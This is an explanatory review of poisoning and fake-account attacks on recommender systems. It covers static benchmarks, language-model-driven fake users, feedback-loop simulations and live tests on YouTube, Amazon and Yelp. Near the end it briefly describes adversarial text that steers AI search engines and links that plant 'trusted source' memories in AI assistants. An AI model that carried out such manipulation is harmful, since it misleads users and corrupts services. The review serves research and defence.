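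That multiple makes the effect look larger than it was. The hit ratio rose from 0.03% to 1.6% in a dataset of 701 users, so 35 fake accounts got an artist recommended to about 11 people. With ten places per list and 1,594 artists, the average artist has a hit ratio of 0.63%. The attack therefore raised artists that the system almost never recommended to about two and a half times the average exposure.

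With 5% fake users, one version of Li and colleagues' attack reached 64% of users in Fang and colleagues' Yelp test. The same method reached 0.6% in Huang and colleagues' test on a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users. The second test used a different model, data and targets, and it reduced every rating to a record that the user had rated the item. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that neural recommenders are safer. For the same reason, hit ratios from different papers are a poor guide to whether attacks have become stronger over the years.

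### Fewer accounts

*IndirectAD*, from November 2025, describes an attack designed to need fewer accounts. The attacker links the target to a "trigger" item that is easier to promote to the intended audience, so that the trigger's appeal carries over to the target. The attacker doesn't know which model the service uses and trains a substitute on part of the data.

The main tests used Amazon book data with 21,965 users and tried to reach a group with similar tastes. Against a matrix factorisation model, five fake accounts raised the target item's hit ratio in that group from zero to 0.38%, and ten raised it to 1.14%. An earlier attack with the same number of accounts left it at zero. The group's percentages are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that the item reached about 4 people with five accounts and 12 with ten. When the audience was a random third of all users, five accounts got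 the item onto only about one recommendation list in 8,500.

On MovieLens, a poisoning ratio of 0.05% was a single fake account. For two of the three models tested on this dataset, the gain from that account was smaller than the difference between two baselines without any attack. The evidence that such small attacks work is therefore stronger for the book data than for the film data.

*IndirectAD* describes 1% of a platform's users as the typical minimum for earlier attacks. Fang and colleagues had already achieved large effects with 0.5%, although their attacker knew much more. Even 0.05% of a service with 100 million users is 50,000 accounts, and tests on about 20,000 users can't establish whether an attack on a large service would need a lower, equal or higher ratio. *IndirectAD* acknowledges that a real attacker would also have to pay for accounts and get past bot detection.

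### Fake users run by language models

Attackers can now use language models to invent plausible users without copying real ones. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini act as each fake user, with a made-up personality that suited the target item. The fake users chose items, rated them and wrote reviews. The attacker needed no access to other people's ratings. The researchers tested the attack on three Amazon datasets with 880 to 3,441 real users, and added 5% fake ones.

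The gains over older methods were uneven. For books, with a matrix factorisation model, the language model's attack got the target item to 18.91% of users, and a simple hand-written rule got it to 18.86%. The language model did almost twice as well as that rule for car products (6.2% against 3.2%) but worse for pet supplies (9.3% against 11.6%). Against recommenders that also use reviews, its hit ratios were between 0.3% and 2.7%. Gu and colleagues give no hit ratios for the unpoisoned models, so it is unclear how much of this exposure came from the attack. The simulated users were harder to detect than older kinds of fake profile with the two detection methods tested.

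By September 2026, researchers had moved on to coordinated groups of fake users. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent directs the group for up to 18 rounds and adjusts the campaign to the recommendations that the fake accounts receive. The attacker cannot see inside the victim's model. On a MovieLens dataset with 943 users, the attack raised the share of recommendation lists containing unpopular target items from 0.18% to 4.0% under a matrix factorisation model, while the next-best attack reached 1.4%. The group attack beat every rival in each of 20 combinations of dataset and model. It also worked better with a stronger language model. In a separate comparison, its hit ratio was 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.2% with the much smaller Gemma 2 2B.

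Only the fake profiles change during the 18 rounds. The real users' data stay the same, so the rounds do not simulate a feedback loop in which users respond to recommendations. Nguyen and colleagues measure success on models trained from scratch on the final mix of real and fake profiles.

An attacker can also change the descriptions of items instead of the interactions. In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) altered the tags and descriptions of films in a recommender that uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model works from texts found by a search step. The attacker tried to promote obscure films and demote popular ones without seeing inside the system. Tailoring the changes to each film made the manipulation up to 50% more effective, while adding the same tags everywhere risked boosting films that were already popular.

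Popular films were easier to manipulate than obscure ones in this test, whereas Lam and Riedl had found obscure films easier to push with fake ratings. The items most at risk thus seem to depend partly on the kind of data the attacker corrupts. An altered description can also affect recommendations for as long as it stays in the catalogue. This kind of persistence involves no feedback from users, and correcting the text could end it.

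### Real fraud had smaller effects

Researchers created all these attacks, but Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, a two-page preliminary study, used suspicious reviews that people had posted on Yelp and Amazon. They trained a matrix factorisation model with and without the suspected spammers, who made up between 3% and 20% of users, and measured the prediction shift, the average change in predicted ratings.

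The shift was between 0.047 and 0.15 points, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 in earlier simulated attacks. Shrestha and colleagues argue that this is too little to promote or demote the targeted products. On Amazon's beauty products, the model predicted honest users' ratings slightly better with the spam included. Still, the spam gave between 0.7% and 26.6% of honest users worse recommendations, depending on the dataset.

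The gap has several possible causes. Real spammers work for many sellers, so their effects are spread over many products, while a simulated attack concentrates on a few targets. Real spammers also don't optimise their profiles against a particular model. The labels are rough, too. On Yelp, anyone with a single review caught by the site's filter counted as a spammer. On Amazon, anyone with a four- or five-star review that at most 40% of voters found helpful counted as one. Some honest people must have been labelled as spammers.

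The comparison may also miss part of the damage. If fake praise led real customers to buy and review a product, their reviews stayed in the data after Shrestha and colleagues removed the spammers, so the "clean" dataset differs from what the site would have collected without the fraud. A simulated attack avoids this problem because researchers add the fake profiles after the real data has been collected, but for the same reason it can't include any customers who were misled.

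### What a single round of training leaves out

A static experiment measures how much the fake profiles raise an item's exposure under the next model, but not how real users respond to that exposure. Researchers have recognised since the start of this line of work that those responses might reinforce an attack. Lam and Riedl cited an experiment in which people shifted their own ratings towards manipulated predictions, and warned that those ratings could then mislead others. They did not include this effect in their own test.

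The published numbers allow a rough estimate of *g*, the number of genuine interactions that each stored interaction attracts per week. If every user who newly has the target on their list looks at it once a week, and 3% of them click, then *g* is roughly the number of weekly clicks divided by the number of fake accounts, each of which interacted with the target once. The 3% is invented, and the calculation treats a click as equal to a fake rating.

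| Experiment | Fake accounts | Real users newly shown the target | Approximate *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Yelp | 58 | 2,590 | 1.3 |
| *IndirectAD*, Amazon books | 10 | 12 | 0.04 |
| Huang and colleagues, Last.fm, unpopular artists | 35 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens, random films | 302 | 50 | 0.005 |

If the service keeps 90% of its old data's weight each week, a boost grows when *g* is above 0.1. The Yelp attack would exceed that threshold even if only one user in 400 clicked, although its growth would slow as it ran out of new people to reach. Under the same assumptions about users, the other three would fade without more fake clicks, so the prediction depends on which benchmark supplies the first step. Even an attack with a high hit ratio could fade, because a model that counts ignored recommendations against an item could make *g* negative.

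Training the model a second time on the same records would produce much the same lists as the first time, because the Yelp data don't show how some 2,600 users would have reacted to a business that only the poisoned model recommends. They record only what people did with whatever they came across at the time. Gu and colleagues faced a related problem in deciding which items their fake users saw. They note that online exposure can't be directly simulated with offline data, and used a rule based on popularity instead. Only the fake users in their experiment respond to what they are shown. To include real users' responses, researchers need either a model of how people behave or a live service.

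## Simulations in which the recommender retrains on its own results

A closed-loop simulation uses simulated users in place of real ones. In each round, the recommender makes a list for every user, a formula or a language model determines what each user clicks on, and those clicks are added to the training data for the next round. Researchers can simulate the same users with and without an attack and compare the results. But they also design the users' behavior, so they partly determine how many genuine interactions each stored fake interaction attracts. If the simulated users click on almost anything, the false boosts from an attack will appear to last.

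### Loops without an attacker

Many of these simulations have no attacker. Researchers built them to test whether a recommender that retrains on its own results makes popular items more popular and users more alike.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compares a recommender that trains once with one that keeps retraining. Its 100 simulated users have fixed tastes, and ten new items appear in every round. Each user picks one item per round, based on both its place on the list and how much they expect to like it. The first recommender trains after 50 rounds and then runs unchanged for another 50, while the second retrains in each of 90 rounds.

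The simulations measured how far each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, compared with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's tastes. After a single training, the overlap rose a little and then fell back to the ideal level. With repeated training it kept growing, and users didn't get more of what they liked. This fits the idea that a distortion needs retraining to last. But the model that trained once could recommend only items that existed when it was trained, so the steady arrival of new items may also have weakened its influence.

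The result depends heavily on how sameness is measured. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) reproduced this simulation and one other in *Simulation as Experiment*. At first they paired users by their true tastes, while Chaney and colleagues had paired them by the recommender's current estimate of those tastes. This difference of one line of code reversed the original finding, because with true tastes, matrix factorisation made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. Both definitions are reasonable. An attack's effect is easier to measure, because the target item's share of the places on people's lists can be counted directly.

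Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from about a million real ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, adding films from each user's recommendations to that user's history and retraining each time. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three, and the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user fell. The histories of women, who were a minority in the data, moved further from their starting point than those of men.

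Their explanation is a short piece of algebra. Suppose that the store holds *D* ratings, that recommended films are more popular than the average stored rating by an amount θ, and that users accept *K* recommendations in a round. The average popularity in the store then rises by

*K*θ / (*D* + *K*)

Adding 6,000 acceptances to a store of a million ratings moves the store about 0.6% of the way towards the recommendations in one round. The movement continues as long as the recommended films stay more popular on average than those in the store, which is an unproven assumption. The simulated users also make this movement easy, because their chance of accepting a film depends only on its rank, not on whether they like it.

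*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate users. Its simulator, RecLoop, has 4,905 users for office products and 19,412 for toys. Each user has a written profile based on a real shopper's history and picks one of five recommended items in each of 15 rounds. The recommender then retrains. Two of the four recommenders score items in the usual way, and the other two are generative, writing a short code for the next item that runs from a broad group to finer detail.

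Exposure generally became more concentrated under all four models. On toys, the Gini coefficient of exposure rose from 0.598 to 0.907 under one conventional model and from 0.903 to 0.916 under one generative model. The generative models mostly did better at keeping users' lists different from each other, but one of them came to rely on fewer opening codes. On office products, its ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. By then, items with other opening codes had become hard to reach, so an attacker's item might gain or lose exposure along with the other items that share its opening code.

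Yang and colleagues ran each setting once and did not check their simulated users against real behaviour. Their simulation and that of Chaney and colleagues also make every user pick something in every round, so even a list of five poor items produces a new interaction. We can't tell from rising concentration what happens to a falsely promoted item. The feedback loop might keep it among the popular items or favour an established rival and push it out.

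### An attack inside the loop

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) adds an attacker to this kind of simulation. Its main runs have 200 accounts, 1,000 items (40 of them targets) and 30 steps. The users' histories come from public records of news reading (MIND), film ratings (MovieLens) and music listening (LastFM). At each step, the fake accounts interact with the targets, the recommender updates, and every ordinary user gets a list of ten items. A formula then sets the probability that the user clicks, likes, comments or shares, based on how well the item fits the user's interests, its quality and freshness, and how much attention it is already getting. The recommender learns from these responses too.

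The main measure is the share of all places on ordinary users' lists that the target items occupy during the run. From this, Li, Shao and Lyu subtract the share in a run without the attack. Both runs have the same users, items (including the targets), recommender and random seed, so the difference comes from the attack. The table gives this added share, averaged over ten pairs of runs.

| Ranking rule | News | Films | Music |
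|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Popularity | 0.026 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| Mixed | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.394 |

The mixed rule, which Li, Shao and Lyu call "feedback" ranking, combines popularity with the user's own interests, the behaviour of similar users, freshness and quality. Under random ranking, the fake activity cannot affect the lists, and the added share was zero to three decimal places. Under popularity ranking on the music data, the targets gained nearly five of the ten places on the average list.

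The eighteenfold gap between news and music under the same popularity rule is harder to explain. Li, Shao and Lyu suggest that people play the same artists repeatedly, while news goes out of date quickly, but they didn't test this. The added share also depended on the model. On music, it was 0.259 with ordinary matrix factorisation and only 0.015 with a version trained to put items in the right order.

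The figures in the table come from the stronger of two attacks, in which the accounts act together in short bursts and make 1,120 fake interactions. A more scattered attack had less effect, but it made only 552, so the comparison can't separate the effect of coordination from that of volume.

A further test used LightGCN, a model that treats users and items as a network and computes each one's vector partly from its neighbours' vectors. The researchers promoted nine films one at a time: three obscure, three of middling popularity and three popular. The fake profiles also rated 20 popular films, which connected them to real users. The added share was near zero with up to 15% fake profiles and at most 0.002 with 20%. With 25% it rose to about 0.035 for all three groups, and 30% did not raise it further. Fake profiles that rated only the target film had almost no effect at any level.

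If the lists had ten places, as in the main runs, an added share of 0.035 means that about a third of them contained the target, because a film can take only one place on each list. But 25% is a very large proportion of fake profiles, 50 times what was enough in Fang and colleagues' static test on Yelp.

The sudden jump resembles the threshold model, in which an item is either on the list or off it. A one-off training test on a smaller MovieLens dataset shows this more clearly. With 5% fake profiles, the target rose by an average of 1,253 places in users' rankings but entered nobody's top 20. With 10%, it entered the top 20 for about 5% of users, and with 20%, for 97%.

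### Fake accounts that never stop

The CoSimRec simulation doesn't test persistence, because no run continues after the attacker has stopped. In its published algorithm, the fake accounts act at every one of the 30 steps, making about 37 fake interactions per step in the stronger attack.

It is also weak evidence of compounding, because the added share is an average over the whole run, and a steady supply of fakes can produce a high average without any help from real users. In the decay model, for example, with 90% of the surplus carrying over at each step, 37 fakes a step would build a surplus of about 350 in 30 steps even if nobody responded to them. Measuring the contribution of genuine interactions would require comparing these runs with others in which the recommender ignores ordinary users' responses, and Li, Shao and Lyu report no such comparison.

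Removing parts of the formula for users' behaviour suggests that exposure depended mainly on the ranking rule and the fake activity. Replacing the formula with one fitted to real news clicks raised the added share on news under the mixed rule from 0.085 to 0.102. Users' responses therefore seem to matter, but probably less than the fake activity in a run this short.

### Changing the ranking

Li, Shao and Lyu also tried six changes to the ranking during the stronger attack, each of which lowers or raises an item's score according to a warning sign.

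| Change to the ranking | Effect on the targets' share | What the service would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise synchronised activity | Fell in all six settings | Which activity is synchronised, without errors |
| Penalise high popularity | Varied widely | Only the interaction counts |
| Penalise near-duplicate content | Often no fall, sometimes a rise | How similar the items are |
| Make lists more varied | Often no fall, sometimes a rise | How similar the items are |
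| Penalise low credibility | Very large fall in several settings | The true labels of the targets |
| All of these together | Very large fall in several settings | The true labels of the targets |

The last two removed over 98% of the targets' share in several cases, but only because the simulation gave the defence information based on which items were targets. They show how much a perfect detector, which no service has, could achieve.

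Penalising synchronised activity is the most promising of the other defences, since a service can detect accounts acting together without knowing which items are fraudulent. In the simulation, however, the signal had no errors and the attack came in synchronised bursts. An attacker who spread the same activity over more time would be harder to catch. A real detector would also flag fan clubs, political campaigns and people sharing news of an emergency, so Li, Shao and Lyu recommend using it to slow or review content rather than to suppress content automatically.

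Making recommendation lists more varied can backfire because it doesn't lower the scores of the items the attacker is promoting. If it removes several similar items that aren't part of the attack, a promoted item may move up.

### When a user's own likes do the work

In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) tested a one-time attack on a recommender whose users are language-model agents, each managing a social media account for a person. The attacker adds 200 posts to a pool of 2,000 ordinary ones. Any later change in an agent's feed comes from its own likes.

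The recommender scores a post by how well it matches the user's profile and how much it resembles what the user recently liked:

score = (similarity to the profile) × (1 + average similarity to the last five liked posts)

The service draws ten posts for the feed at random from the 100 with the highest scores. It stops showing a post once the agent has liked it.

The attacker's posts form five stages, from close to the user's profile to far from it, and likes for each stage help the next into the feed. Suppose that an ordinary post needs a profile similarity of 0.80 to become a candidate, and that a last-stage post has 0.68. While the agent has no likes, the last-stage post loses. Once the agent has liked five posts from the stage before, each post's profile similarity is multiplied by one plus its similarity to those liked posts, which is 0.95 for the last-stage post and 0.58 for the ordinary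 one. The last-stage post then scores 0.68 × 1.95 = 1.33 and the ordinary one 0.80 × 1.58 = 1.26, so the last-stage post gets in. Because likes can at most double a score, the attack fails if a post's profile similarity is too low. Xing and colleagues' theory puts the lowest workable similarity at about 0.59 in an idealised version of this example.

The experiment ran for 400 rounds with 50 user profiles and six language models. The stages appeared roughly in order. Last-stage posts first filled half of the ten-post feed in round 179 on average with the fastest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and in round 247 with the slowest, Llama 3.1 8B. Between 48 and 69 of the 200 posts became candidates only because of the likes, since they matched the profile too poorly to qualify otherwise. The mechanism worked even with GPT-5.4-nano, which liked the posts about as often as it liked ordinary ones, so the agents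 didn't need to find them especially attractive.

"Half the feed" describes the first round in which this happened, not a lasting state. Each user's pool had only 40 last-stage posts to contribute to the 100 candidates, so an average feed of ten posts could include at most four of them. A feed with five had more than the average by chance.

This is better evidence about time than CoSimRec provides, because the effect develops long after the attacker's only action. It is also narrower, because the loop runs through one user's history and no model retrains, so the posts don't become more visible to anyone else. Xing and colleagues left out other users' likes and the age of posts, both of which would matter on a real network. X's 48-hour age limit on posts in the main feed might not leave time for the later stages.

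The loop may also be easy to break. The score depends only on the last five likes, so five likes for unrelated posts would displace the attacker's. Liked posts also leave the feed, so the supply runs down. Xing and colleagues found that using the last 10 or 20 likes instead of five slowed the later stages slightly, because likes for early-stage posts then kept favouring more posts of the same kind.

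### Recommenders with written memories

Some experimental recommenders represent each user and item with a short written memory instead of a vector. After an interaction, a language model rewrites one or both memories, which takes the place of retraining. An item's memory gradually collects reasons why people liked it, and the next user who comes across the item may pick up those reasons.

*VirusCascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed a false claim through a simulated recommender that retrains on its own results, with 100 ordinary users. The researchers added one user whose memory contained four unusual phrases, and removed it after the first round. By the fifth round, at least one of the phrases had appeared in the memories of 38% of the ordinary users, compared with 2% in runs without the planted user. The claim reached 34% of the users who shared an item with the planted user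 and 7% of the most distant ones. In a control test, the planted user made the same choices but carried no claim, and no ordinary user picked up the claim. These results suggest that a claim can spread after its source is removed, but the test did not measure the rank of a target item.

Hao and colleagues then tested an attacker who promotes an obscure product by rewriting its description and controlling a few fake accounts, up to 5% of the number of real users. In one experiment of 20 rounds, the fake accounts acted only at the start. The share of users with the product in their top 20 fell as ordinary interactions accumulated, but it stayed measurable to the end. This experiment comes closest of these simulations to testing persistence, and it suggests that the boost fades slowly and does not compound.

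That interpretation has two problems. The fake accounts stopped, but the rewritten description apparently stayed in the catalogue, so some of the remaining boost may come from false text that the system was still using. The results also don't include the product's exposure without an attack. Each user's top 20 came from only 100 candidates, so a random order would put any candidate there for 20% of users. An obscure product might normally do worse than that, but measuring how much of its later exposure was due to the attack would require a matched run without the attack.

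The items' memories seem to account for part of the attack's effect. In one of the systems, on music album data, the attack put the product in the top 20 recommendations for 54.5% of users, compared with 20.2% when only the users' memories could change.

*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how poisoned descriptions and memories spread between 100 users and 50 to 200 films. In the main runs, the attacker controlled a quarter of each. The share of honest memories containing the planted material rose quickly and then levelled off. Ordinary interactions helped the agents recover, and systems built on newer language models were harder to contaminate.

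The attack material persisted more in items' memories than in users'. In one standard setting, it was present in 32% of honest users' memories and 63% of honest items' memories. A defence that cut off suspected attackers reduced the share to 6% for users but only to 47% for items.

Hu and colleagues compare this with a disease that people can catch again after recovering. The comparison helps to explain why a plateau is not evidence of persistence. Let *x* be the contaminated share of honest agents, *a* the rate at which attackers contaminate clean agents, β the rate at which contaminated honest agents pass the material on, and γ the rate of recovery:

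*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + (*a* + β*x*(*t*))(1 − *x*(*t*)) − γ*x*(*t*)

Systems that reach the same level of contamination during an attack can differ after it ends. In two invented examples, both with γ = 0.2, contamination levels off at about 41% while the attack continues. The first has active attackers and little spread between honest agents (*a* = 0.1, β = 0.1), and the second has weak attackers and more spread (*a* = 0.017, β = 0.3). When the attackers leave, contamination dies out in the first system but settles at a third in the second. Hu and colleagues' attackers stay in the system, so we can't tell from their curves which kind it is. They also measured contaminated memories rather than recommendations, and a film whose description has changed may not have moved in anyone's ranking.

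### Invented users, small catalogues and short runs

The users are the weakest part of all these simulations, because their willingness to click largely sets the growth factor. In *The Like Trap*, the agents liked 3.9% of the best-matching ordinary posts when Llama 3.1 8B simulated the users and 16.2% when Qwen 3.5 9B did. If the number of genuine interactions per stored one, *g*, is proportional to that rate, switching from Llama to Qwen could raise *g* from 0.04 to about 0.17. With 90% of the surplus carrying over each period, the same attack would fade with Llama and grow with Qwen.

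Simulations are rarely checked against real people. Li, Shao and Lyu fitted one formula to real news clicks and tested it on a later day. Given a clicked item and an unclicked one, the formula ranked the clicked one higher 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They had no such check for films or music. They also used a language model to score the options for some users in the news data. Its rankings agreed only moderately with the formula's, and the added share was close to zero, but those runs lasted only three steps.

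Small catalogues and small audiences make an attack look stronger than it would be on a larger service. In CoSimRec, 1,120 fake interactions enter a community of 200 accounts, and the attacker's 40 items are 4% of the catalogue. The same share of a million-item catalogue would be 40,000 items. When Li, Shao and Lyu increased the number of users to 1,000 without giving the attacker more resources, the attack's added share on music fell. Hao and colleagues found the same effect when they went from 100 to 500 users while keeping five fake accounts. Neither test shows that large services are safer, since an attacker could buy more accounts.

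Short runs can be enough to tell growth from decay. After 30 steps, a surplus that shrinks by 2% per step is down to 55% of its starting size, and one that grows by 2% is up to 181%. Matched runs remove enough noise to tell these apart. Slower changes, such as an audience running out or a service replacing its catalogue, require longer runs, and it isn't clear how many days on a real service one simulated step represents.

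CoSimRec could therefore test persistence with a small change, and its code is public. The fake accounts would stop at step 15, and the comparison with the matched run would cover only later steps. A third run, in which the recommender ignored ordinary users' responses, would show how much of the remaining boost came from those responses.

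## Attacks tested on live services

A test on a live service uses the real recommender instead of a simulated one. Three teams published such tests between 2013 and 2019, covering eight services in total. Each team planted false visits and then checked what the services recommended. The companies have since changed their software, so the results are mainly of historical interest. None of the teams checked whether an item promoted to all users stayed promoted after the false visits stopped.

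### False entries in one person's history

*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) reports the earliest test, which used profile pollution. Web pages sent hidden requests from a visitor's browser, planting videos, searches and product views in the visitor's history on YouTube, Google and Amazon.

YouTube then listed 20 to 40 suggestions beside a video, two of which depended on the user's history. On new accounts, the attack worked for each of 100 popular channels, filling both places with the channel's videos beside all 114 test videos. It also worked for a video that the researchers had just uploaded. To link it to a second upload, they had volunteers watch one after the other, and fewer than 70 views of each were enough.

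Real accounts were harder to influence. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a promoted video beside each of the three videos they watched next. Longer histories seemed to offer some protection, but one account with almost 3,500 earlier viewings still showed promoted videos nearly 80% of the time. The volunteers watched their three videos right after the attack, and Xing and colleagues say it is unclear how long the effect lasts. The researchers expected it to last for some time because YouTube was still basing suggestions on videos people had watched two weeks earlier.

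Amazon used a shorter history, basing its home page on the visitor's latest search and most recently viewed products, which it stored in the browser. The attack put about 78% of best-selling products on the home page, but the visitor's next search would have replaced the planted search.

The Google test is the only one of the three that separates short-lived from lasting effects. Google adjusted results to a user's last few searches, so someone who searched for "inexpensive furniture" and then "maternity clothes" tended to get cheap maternity clothes. It also adjusted results to the user's whole search history. Xing and colleagues planted one to three searches to exploit the recent searches and 25 to exploit the whole history. An attack succeeded if it raised a page already among the first ten results or brought a lower page into the first ten. For attacks on the whole history, the page also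 had to keep its improved position through 20 searches on unrelated topics.

| Method | Pages already in the first ten | Pages on the second or third screen | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 371 of 846 (44%) | 358 of 1,290 (28%) | At most four searches or ten minutes |
| Longer-term | 851 of 4,959 (17%) | 80 of 11,020 (under 1%) | 72% of 100 successes survived 60 more searches |

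The longer-term method could therefore keep a well-placed page high in the results, but it almost never raised an obscure one. The 17% figure overstates how often an attacker would succeed with one untested set of search terms, because the researchers tried up to 25 sets for each page and counted a success if any of them worked. On ten volunteers' real accounts, 78% of the longer-term attacks that had worked on new accounts worked again, compared with 97% of the short-term ones.

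If the lasting successes disappeared at a steady rate, 72% survival over 60 searches means that about half a percent of those remaining were lost with each search, and half would be gone after about 127 searches. Nobody clicked on the promoted pages between checks, so this slow decay happened without feedback. The test is therefore evidence about *r*, the share of old data that still counts, but not about *g*, the genuine interactions that each stored interaction attracts.

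### False co-visits

Yang, Gong and Cai tried to change the lists that everyone sees, whereas profile pollution changes what one person sees. They injected fake co-visits, in which a script opens two items one after the other, to get a target item into the "also viewed" lists of other items, which they called anchors.

They attacked YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn for three weeks, after spending about a week estimating quantities the services kept hidden. On each service, they picked 20 targets to promote and 20 to demote. Every 12 hours, their system checked the recommendation lists and replaced anchors on which the attack had failed for two or more rounds. On YouTube, a single computer injected about 2,400 fake co-visits per round. The anchors there had between 500 and 10,000 views, because more popular videos would have needed more computing power or time.

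On YouTube, both promotion and demotion attacks worked on more than half of the chosen anchor videos. Each promoted video appeared beside more than 200 anchors on average, and those anchors together had over 600,000 past views. The study did not measure how many people saw the promoted videos there or clicked on them.

Results on the other services were weaker. eBay hid its view counts and gave much more weight to registered users, and the attack succeeded on a smaller share of anchors. On Yelp, the average target entered the recommendation lists of more than 20 restaurants. Some entries in Yelp's three-place lists were never displaced, perhaps because businesses had paid for them. On LinkedIn, a target entered about 15 lists.

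Amazon based a product's recommendation list on views only if the product had fewer than about five recent purchases. Once the product sold more, Amazon switched to a list based on purchases, and a target that an attack had placed in the old list lost its place. This switch happened to some anchors after successful attacks. Yang, Gong and Cai left those products out of their results, so the published Amazon figures exclude some of the boosts that did not last.

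Neither the paper nor Yang, Gong and Cai's conference slides include any check after the injection stopped. The paper states that a target video will appear to anyone who later views the anchor, but this is an assumption. The researchers may have had data that could partly show whether the promotions lasted. On a service with public view counts, such as YouTube, their method stops adding visits for an anchor once the target appears beside it. If the target appeared in the first week, that anchor could have gone two weeks without new fake visits. But they recorded cumulative results, which don't show whether the early successes were still in place on day 21.

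The similarity formulas that such services published suggest what a follow-up might have found. YouTube's product formula ranks the items in an anchor's list only by the fraction of each item's visits that it shares with the anchor, because the anchor's total visits are the same for every item.

Suppose a new target has 100 visits, all of them fake co-visits with one anchor, so the fraction of its visits shared with the anchor is 1. If 100 real people click through from the anchor, the fraction is 200/200, which is still 1. The boost lasts but cannot grow, and it would last even if nobody clicked. If the 100 real visits came from elsewhere instead, the fraction would fall to 100/200, so wider popularity would hurt the target in the anchor's recommendation list.

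Amazon's square-root formula ranks items by shared visits divided by the square root of the item's total visits. The same 100 clicks from the anchor raise this score from 10 to 14.1. Here genuine clicks can compound the boost, as long as rival items don't gain clicks just as fast. Both calculations assume that the service never discards old visits, and they leave out the other signals that real services used.

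### One account's lists and everyone's lists

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of effect directly in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*. They studied an attacker who controls a Wi-Fi router or proxy server and inserts code into unencrypted web pages, so that people's browsers open chosen items in the background. The researchers used only their own router and accounts, and simulated the larger attacks with scripts.

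For each service, the researchers paired target items with anchor items whose recommendation lists did not yet include them, and visited each pair together for one week, or two weeks in one test. Anonymous visits were meant to change the anchor's list for everyone, while visits from a logged-in account only had to change it for that account.

| Service | Pairs promoted for everyone | Pairs promoted for the visiting account |
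|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market (a Chinese app store) | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Taobao (a Chinese shopping site) | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68% on average over nine accounts |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

On YouTube, changing one account's suggestions was about ten times as easy as changing everyone's. The seven anchor videos for which the attack changed everyone's suggestions averaged 75,700 views, compared with 2.4 million for all 100. Likes and comments worked better than anonymous visits. When nine accounts liked both videos in a pair and left short comments, 15 of 100 target videos rose in everyone's suggestions. The researchers did not try this on Yelp, where fake comments could have misled diners.

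Planted viewing histories got videos onto the YouTube home page, more often when the account's earlier history had been cleared. None of the 50 planted products appeared on Taobao's home page. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Taobao used the space for products it wanted to promote itself.

They report no comparison with pairs they did not attack. They chose anchors that resembled the targets, so a few pairs might have become linked that week anyway. This hardly matters for 41 successes out of 50 but could matter for 7 out of 100.

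The 2017 attack on YouTube succeeded on over half of the anchors, but Yang, Gong and Cai had deliberately chosen anchors with at most 10,000 views, so the later result doesn't show that YouTube had become much safer. The change at Yelp, from more than 20 restaurants per target to none, is also hard to interpret because the two teams chose their anchors differently.

Four of the seven successes on YouTube came on the first day, and the last came on the seventh. On 360 App Market, most came within two days. The curves stop when the attack ends, so they show how fast the lists changed but not how long the changes lasted.

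### What newer recommenders change

Yang, Gong and Cai said they couldn't tell whether their attack would work on the new neural-network recommender that Google had described for YouTube. Much of the later research has not tested attacks on live services. The experiments in *AlignPoison*, for example, use public datasets instead.

Some live tests have targeted AI search engines, which read web pages and then recommend products. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) tested manipulative text on Bing Copilot and Perplexity. In one test, the search engine always recommended both of two cameras, but after an attack promoting one, it recommended the other less often. In a related test, the attack made the model up to 7.2 times as likely to select a plugin, an add-on it can choose to use, as a comparable rival. When several sellers used the technique, they all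 lost visibility. The model reads the text while it is answering, so the effect may end once the text is removed.

Attacks on AI assistants with memory are closer to the 2013 attacks. Microsoft (2026) found about 50 prompts from 31 companies in links it reviewed over 60 days. Clicking one of these links sent the user's assistant a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source. This was an observational review, not a controlled test. Microsoft reports that how well the prompts worked and how long they lasted varied between assistants and over time. A stored memory entry, like an altered item description, can last without a feedback loop.

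Short-video feeds have made the feedback loop between a user's history and recommendations much faster. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) describes tests with automated accounts that were each assigned particular interests. The feed strongly amplified matching videos, typically within the first 200 watched. A polluted history might therefore affect recommendations within a day or two of normal use. The user's real behaviour might also displace it quickly, but the tests did not show this because the accounts kept to their assigned interests.

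Short-video feeds also collect more evidence against a dull item. When a shopper doesn't click on a product in a list, the service can't determine whether they noticed it. A short-video app plays each video automatically, so every showing produces either some viewing time or a quick swipe. If the recommender learns from those swipes, real users could end a false boost sooner than they would have on YouTube in 2013.

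### Why careful tests stay small

Researchers can measure compounding on a live service only by letting real people click on a falsely promoted item for long enough to tell whether the effect grows, but ethical tests are designed to prevent this exposure.

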